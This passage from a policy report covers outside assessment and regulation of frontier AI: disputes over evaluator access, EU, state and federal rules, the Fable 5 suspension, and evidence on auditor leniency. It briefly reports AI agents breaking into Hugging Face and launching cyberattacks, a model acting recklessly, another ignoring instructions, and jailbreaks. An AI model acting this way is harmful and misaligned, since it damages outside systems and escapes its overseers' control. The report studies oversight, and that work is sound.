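OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement, which denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and declines to give details, saying that employment matters are private. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI fires 3 researchers over data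 mishandling allegations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its findings and the researchers can only describe what they were told. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee could break a rule about sharing information while trying to help an evaluator do useful work.

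Whoever is right, other employees will say less if they believe that speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired. The researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. A list of approved employees could help, because the people on it have clear permission to talk. It doesn't help someone who has noticed a problem but isn't on the list, and the rule that Apollo must tell OpenAI about such a person may deter them completely.

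Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened. OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR six weeks later, although METR got less than it had asked for.

### Documents, safeguards and releases

The clearest changes have been to documents. Anthropic corrected or clarified its risk reports after METR objected, and in the case of the chain-of-thought training it also learned something about its own model. Corrections matter because directors and regulators may rely on the reports. But the number of objections can also fall because a company has improved the wording without reducing the risk. For instance, Anthropic's expected correction to the staff survey would make the count accurate but wouldn't make the survey better evidence.

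Outside reviews have also led to some changes in safeguards. OpenAI says it repaired the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found, and that their findings helped strengthen a system it was already expanding. These are probably the most valuable results so far, since a real agent could have used those weaknesses, but their value depends on repairs that no outsider has confirmed. METR's other recommendations would go further. In March it urged Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of its coding agent, instead of 10 per cent.

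It is hard to find a release that an outside reviewer delayed or stopped. METR's reviews of Anthropic covered models already in use. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, but because its own tests showed that the model often ignored instructions. Reviewers may have influenced other decisions in private, and a company that expects criticism may hold back a weak model before anyone outside sees it.

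The embedded evaluators are better placed to affect a release because they can examine a model while OpenAI is still training it. But most of them will study the model or its tests, not the people who decide what to do with the results. The exception is Transluce, which plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model is ready for the public.

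## Who has legal power to refuse or withdraw approval of an AI system?

The outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI could object to a model but couldn't stop its release. Public authorities have more power, although in late 2026 developers need approval from hardly any of them before releasing a frontier model. Most of their powers apply after release, when they can demand documents, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The last two rows of the table are proposals.

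| Regime | Who assesses | Can anyone block or reverse a release? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer, outside evaluators under a voluntary code, and the European Commission if it chooses | Not beforehand; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | The developer or an outside body, depending on the use | Yes, before and after sale | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
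| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors whom the state designates or registers | No | Criteria due by January 2028, compulsory registration from January 2029 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors | It requires audits, which are not approvals | Annual audits from 2028 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, which reports to a state office | No approval needed before release | From January 2027 |
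| US testing arrangement | Federal agencies | Officially no | Since June 2026 |
| White House Accord | The company and an outside auditor | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Yes, by barring foreign access | Used in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Through a court, in the June draft | Not law |
| California's November proposals | Licensed verifiers and state officials | Yes, by emergency order | Not law |

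### The EU's two systems

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems with certain high-risk uses. Developers do not need permission to release a general-purpose model. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

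Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can start by asking for documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

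The Act defines systemic risk to include "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects. The word "actual" lets the Commission act on harm that has already happened, even if no assessor could have predicted it. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have had trouble applying it to the internal research model that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

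Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and find nobody suitable. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to give the European Commission a report on the model at about the time of release, but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

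High-risk systems are closer to ordinary certified products. Before selling one, the developer needs a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. The system's use determines who carries it out:

- In seven of the eight areas that the Act lists, including hiring, education and law enforcement, developers assess themselves.
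- In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, developers may assess themselves only if they fully apply official technical standards or specifications. If none exist, or the developer follows only part of them, an outside "notified body" has to do it.
- If the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, that check also covers the AI.

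EU law requires an outside assessor for biometric systems when there are no standards to assess them against. This is a reasonable precaution, though the assessor must then work without the standards that would have made the judgement easier. Developers of hiring software can assess their own systems whether or not standards exist.

A notified body can refuse to issue a certificate, and it can suspend or withdraw one it has issued. Certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. National authorities can also order a developer to fix a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. This power is the most useful one for unforeseen failures, because the developer can't avoid the order by showing that the system met the requirements.

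None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### California regulates the auditors first

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough expertise, how they measure risk and how they handle conflicts of interest. These verifiers may take money from the companies they assess if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

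SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it states that the criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. Developers still have some reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from a system, an audit to one of the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. That is a fair description of the law, which specifies what the agency should consider but lets it decide how much expertise is enough.

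The second law regulates who may work as an auditor. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits of whether a company's controls comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove offenders from the register. This will let California stop auditors from working, but the state does not yet have a general power to stop an AI model.

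That may change soon. Newsom ordered agencies to implement both laws faster and asked four experts to advise on stronger ones. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Under its main proposals, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

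UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, to use the proposed shutdown power, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Their order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift it once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act. The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

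These are only recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. In the meantime, California can bring ordinary lawsuits. The week the report came out, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

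### Illinois and New York

Unlike California's current law, Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory, requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit may examine how a company manages risk but come too late to affect the release of some new models.

New York's RAISE Act relies on disclosure. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's frontier law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York gives them 72 hours to report, and a new office in its financial regulator oversees the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*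 (2026).

### Voluntary promises and a federal bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company would not break the law by ignoring its auditor.

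The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, says the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke their licences.

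The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft did not let auditors block a model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that an auditor would notify federal and participating state attorneys general, who could ask a court for an injunction.

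The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through certain means, such as a cyberattack. An auditor working from that definition has little reason to look for harms nobody has foreseen. If such a harm occurred, the company could also argue in its defence that it was not foreseeable.

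The FRONTIER Act, which would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, may not pass in its present form. In September it was waiting for a committee hearing, which its sponsor hoped to get in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and it is unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

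### Voluntary testing that became a licence

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up an officially voluntary testing programme in which developers could give the government early access to frontier models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued at the time that the order really created a licensing system. Later that month, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he claimed that events had proved him right. By then the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

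Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew how to qualify for the licence. He wrote that even officials didn't know what safety standard would satisfy them, so they would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. The testing programme was classified, and he doubted the government would publish its standard. He also thought the administration lacked the expertise to write a good one. Officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, within days of hiring him.

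Ball's prediction that officials would always refuse was too strong, since they let Fable 5 return at the end of June. But his description of the system as a licence fits what happened. A company that needs the government's goodwill can't treat a request as optional, especially after seeing what the government can do to a competitor. Ball's essay carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views, which suggests a connection with OpenAI, a company that the arrangement was delaying. His argument about missing criteria doesn't depend on that connection, and Anthropic made a similar argument.

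### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

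*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order relied on export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it the first known use of those powers in this way. They were a poor fit for the problem because the order on its face applied only to foreigners, and if criminals could misuse Fable 5, American criminals could too.

Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Their letter to Anthropic gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* cites a Reuters report that the government wanted assurance that nobody would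 use the model to harm US citizens.

Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would remain possible, and it argued that recalling every model with one would halt new releases across the industry. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising the problem, but several cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

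On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" in the United States use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that it did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

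Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had led to the suspension. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a criterion that another developer could hardly use to test its own model.

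The suspension showed that a government can withdraw a frontier model within days of its release, far sooner than an annual or six-monthly audit could lead to action. It also showed that an authority may consider only a narrow range of risks. The government said it was concerned about users who might get past the safeguards, whereas the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic disclosed in July came from the model's own recklessness.

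### Should approval be compulsory before release?

The best argument for compulsory approval is that some harm can't be undone. Recalling a model does little good once it has helped someone start an epidemic. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to produce evidence before earning any money from the model. A veto is most useful when a developer has strong reasons to ignore good objections, as frontier developers do because of heavy commercial pressure.

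Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy framework would let the government block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI's blueprint from the same period gave the government an advisory role. Anthropic repeated its view on the day it lost Fable 5, when it called for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

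Ball argues that delaying a model's release does serious harm. A developer earns back much of what it spent on training in the few months before competitors catch up. Developers also learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while an official is holding it back. He also worries that if only the government and a few large companies can use the best models, they will gain power that the public can't check. The argument about learning from use is weaker for the most dangerous abilities, where developers might be learning from a disaster, but it applies well to ordinary mistakes such as blocking harmless requests.

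Compulsory assessment may also become a formality. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. Both could be right, because forcing a company to run a demanding test is much easier than forcing it to look for problems the test doesn't cover.

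An agency can approve an AI system without a complete list of possible failures, but the approval is less reliable. It can ask whether the developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risk without naming every way a catastrophe might happen. This open standard gives officials a lot of discretion, and a developer may not know in advance whether it has done enough. But most of Ball's objections are to criteria that nobody knows. An agency could fix much of that problem, though not the incomplete list of failures, by publishing which tests it runs, how long its review takes, who decides and how to appeal.

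Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a release licence would not have applied to it. California's proposal to test models throughout training would cover development, but officials would have to keep track of systems that change from week to week.

### What powers after release can do

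When nobody foresaw a failure, the damage depends largely on how soon someone stops the system. If a fault does the same amount of harm every day, an authority that withdraws the system after 10 days instead of 100 prevents 90 per cent of the harm it would have done over the 100 days. If all the harm comes on the first day, withdrawing the system after 10 days prevents none of it.

Withdrawing approval in time also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Neither California's proposed shutdown power nor a 48-hour reporting deadline would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI traced it to its own agents only after the intrusion was over. To stop it, officials would have needed to hear about the earlier warning signs. Laws that require reports only of serious incidents may not cover such signs, because nobody has been harmed yet.

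A related problem is how much evidence an authority needs before it can act. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". California's shutdown proposal has a similarly high threshold. A high threshold makes sense for an order that takes effect before a judge has seen it, and the Fable case shows why a developer would want that protection. The EU can start with milder measures, because the Commission can ask for documents or an evaluation long before it considers a recall.

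Withdrawal hardly works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can remove the files from its website, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for a dangerous open-weight model than for one like Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off for all users on the day it received the order.

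## Does it matter who pays the assessor?

Under most proposals for licensed AI auditors, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. A regulator that waits for an auditor's warning before acting would then depend on someone who wants the developer to hire them again. Other industries have used this arrangement for decades, and in one of them researchers ran an experiment to measure how much it distorts the results.

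### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who measures pollutants in its air and water and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reformed version of this system over two years at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

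The existing system had safeguards like those now proposed for AI. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, 29 per cent of audit readings in the unreformed group falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, probably because a very clean result would have attracted more attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

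The researchers made four changes for 233 randomly chosen plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

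Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

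Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. Without those checks, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee by bribing the auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The experiment is weaker evidence for a payment pool alone than for all four changes together.

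An AI assessor's work is also harder to check than a pollution auditor's. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. If an assessor reports finding no serious failure modes in an AI model, a second team may also miss any that the first one missed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They thought repeat readings were a good substitute in Gujarat. For AI, auditing games with planted faults may be the more practical choice, though they test only for faults that somebody has thought of.

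### When the worst applicants want the seal most

A lenient assessor can do more harm when seeking its approval is voluntary, because of adverse selection. This occurs when people know more about their own quality than outsiders do, and the worst of them are the most eager to accept an offer. Bad drivers, for example, may want more car insurance than good ones.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among websites that displayed privacy seals. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's software on a virtual computer to look for spyware. His table covers about half a million popular sites.

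| Group of sites | Number | Share judged untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal. The difference remained when he controlled for sites' popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

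A TRUSTe certificate was a cheap way for a site with something to hide to look respectable. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe also had a different aim from SiteAdvisor. Its rules mostly covered how sites disclosed and used personal information, so a site could follow them and still send users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that users take a seal as a sign of generally good conduct. His results therefore show that the seal misled users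 about junk mail and spyware, but not that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have declined. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4 per cent in the table covers only popular sites.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could exploit until users noticed.

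An assessor can take applicants' money without becoming as lenient as TRUSTe. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants in more detail and required them to join their local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints. The sites it certified did better than average, but only three of them failed, which is too few to rule out chance. Being strict also hurt BBBOnLine's business. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

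A law that requires every frontier developer to be audited removes this kind of adverse selection, because the worst developers have to apply along with the best. But if developers can still choose their auditors, the worst of them can look for the most lenient one.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did much the same with credit ratings. They bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, writes that if an agency refused to give the top grade, AAA, the bank would go to a more compliant one. A strict agency would have lost market share during the boom. The penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

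Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one rating agency judged the same kind of security. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had staff who could have warned investors better.

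Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the business at stake.

### Why reputation is a weak check

An assessor that passes bad systems should eventually lose its reputation and its clients. This happened to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. But this threat deters leniency only if the loss is large and likely enough to outweigh the fees that leniency brings in.

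Suppose an assessor can keep a client worth $1 million a year by approving weak systems, but would lose $20 million of future business if anyone found out. Leniency is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent a year. In Gujarat's reformed system, where a fifth of readings were repeated, a persistently dishonest auditor's chance of exposure was very likely higher than that. If only a failure expected once in 50 years could expose the assessor, the chance is 2 per cent a year, and leniency earns the assessor an average of $600,000 a year, net of expected losses.

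A system's failure may not do much damage to a lenient assessor's reputation. If nobody foresaw the failure, the public can't easily tell a lenient assessor from a careful one that was unlucky. Both gave a favourable verdict, and both can say that nobody had predicted the failure. The careful assessor spent more on the work but gets the same blame. Only an inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod revealed that QinetiQ, anxious to keep its client, had signed off reports it hadn't read.

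An assessor also can't lose more than it owns, however much harm its mistake allows. Scholl points out that a firm that audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments avoid putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. Governments could become similarly reluctant to close AI assessors, because very few organisations can assess a frontier model.

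### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Despite these problems, some researchers want to use competition between private assessors to regulate AI. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch whenever they liked. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the government would license only those that could show they achieved the required results. Clark, who works at Anthropic, and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019. They mainly want to attract private investment in new ways of overseeing AI, which they doubt governments will develop themselves.

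The proposal works best when results are frequent enough to count. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is a private regulator for self-driving cars. If its clients' cars crashed too often, the government would soon know and could withdraw the regulator's licence. It is much harder to judge regulators by catastrophes. Suppose each of ten developers had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing one, which would be alarmingly high. There would still be a 74 per cent chance of three years without any, in which case all their regulators would look successful.

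Fathom's version uses "independent verification organisations" to test AI systems against government standards. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Developers would seek voluntary verification for its legal and commercial advantages. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part.

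Scholl thinks the market would fail in either case, because verifiers would win business by applying the lowest standard the government allowed, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators fine their clients, but under Fathom's plan, Scholl writes, the only serious penalty a verifier could impose would also lose it the client. Customers might not demand stricter verification either, since much of the harm from an AI failure could fall on other people. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar complaint about the federal FRONTIER Act and a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five verifiers.

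Defenders of the model rely on the licence to prevent this. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, stress that verifiers would design and run the tests themselves, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Freedman runs Fathom, so he is defending his own organisation's proposal. Hadfield and Freedman also expect developers to seek verification for protection in court. A bill in Ohio, for example, would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. But this incentive could also increase demand for lenient verifiers, since a developer that mainly wants legal protection has little reason to pay for a harder test.

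Scholl has the better evidence on licensing. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and the US government had certified the credit rating agencies, but leniency was still widespread in both cases. A government can revoke a licence only if it finds out that the verifier has been lenient, and the defenders haven't explained how it would find out when the failures may not appear for years.

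He is less convincing when he argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their tests. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could compete in other ways. The Gujarat researchers paid accurate auditors more, and an AI regulator could similarly give more work to verifiers that detected more planted faults without raising false alarms. Verifiers would then have a reason to innovate that didn't depend on pleasing developers, but they might become too specialised in the kinds of fault that the regulator planted most often.

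### Who pays AI evaluators now?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for AI assessment organisations. It estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in public funding. Commercial firms such as Irregular, which built the exercises involved in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, work for the developers.

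Donations fund METR, but AI companies have also given it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they measure and charge for use). METR's donation page rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's Elizabeth Barnes describes a looser policy, under which METR was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. She also acknowledges that free access to models gives METR a conflicting incentive.

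Philanthropy can pay for computing too. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, and $22.7 million for general support in October. Epoch AI studies AI trends and doesn't certify developers, but a similar grant could let an assessor buy computing instead of accepting it from the companies it assesses. The assessor would then depend on its donors, who may hold shares in AI companies or have their own views about AI.

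An assessor that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could lose them future access. In Jefferson Public Radio's report, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A rule that payment can't depend on the result, like the one in California's SB 813, doesn't solve this problem, because the developer can pay the agreed fee and never invite the assessor back.

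### Changing who pays and who chooses

The table compares ways of funding assessments. In each case, who chooses the assessor may matter as much as who pays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an assessor | Developer | Developer | The assessor wants the next contract |
| Licensed market | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | The government may not notice leniency |
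| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors | The assessor wants future access |
| Pool or levy with random assignment | An independent body, by lot | All developers, possibly with government | Few assessors have the right skills |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | The worst losses may exceed the cover |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool for evaluators. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding. If companies contribute voluntarily, though, they can threaten to stop when they dislike the findings. A compulsory levy avoids this, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could greatly increase the number of assessors. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of AI spending would raise $100 million, somewhat more than the AI Security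 Institute's annual budget.

Trout (2024) proposes a different compulsory charge, in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. He recommends setting the fee by the amount of effective computing power, with independent experts modelling the risks. This would give developers a financial reason to care about risk before anything goes wrong. But if the fee depended mainly on computing power, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for runs of equal size.

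Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where more than 30 firms competed to take the same standard measurements. AI assessors tend to specialise, for instance in deception or biological weapons, and there may be only two or three suitable organisations for a job. Choosing between them at random would still stop the developer from picking the friendliest one. The rules would also have to require the developer to give any chosen assessor the same access, or it could hinder one it didn't want by restricting what that assessor could see.

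Insurers have more reason than most clients to want an accurate assessment, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets no reward for also protecting the neighbours, whereas a company that insures the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. AI Frontiers therefore favours compulsory liability insurance over letting developers hire their own verifiers.

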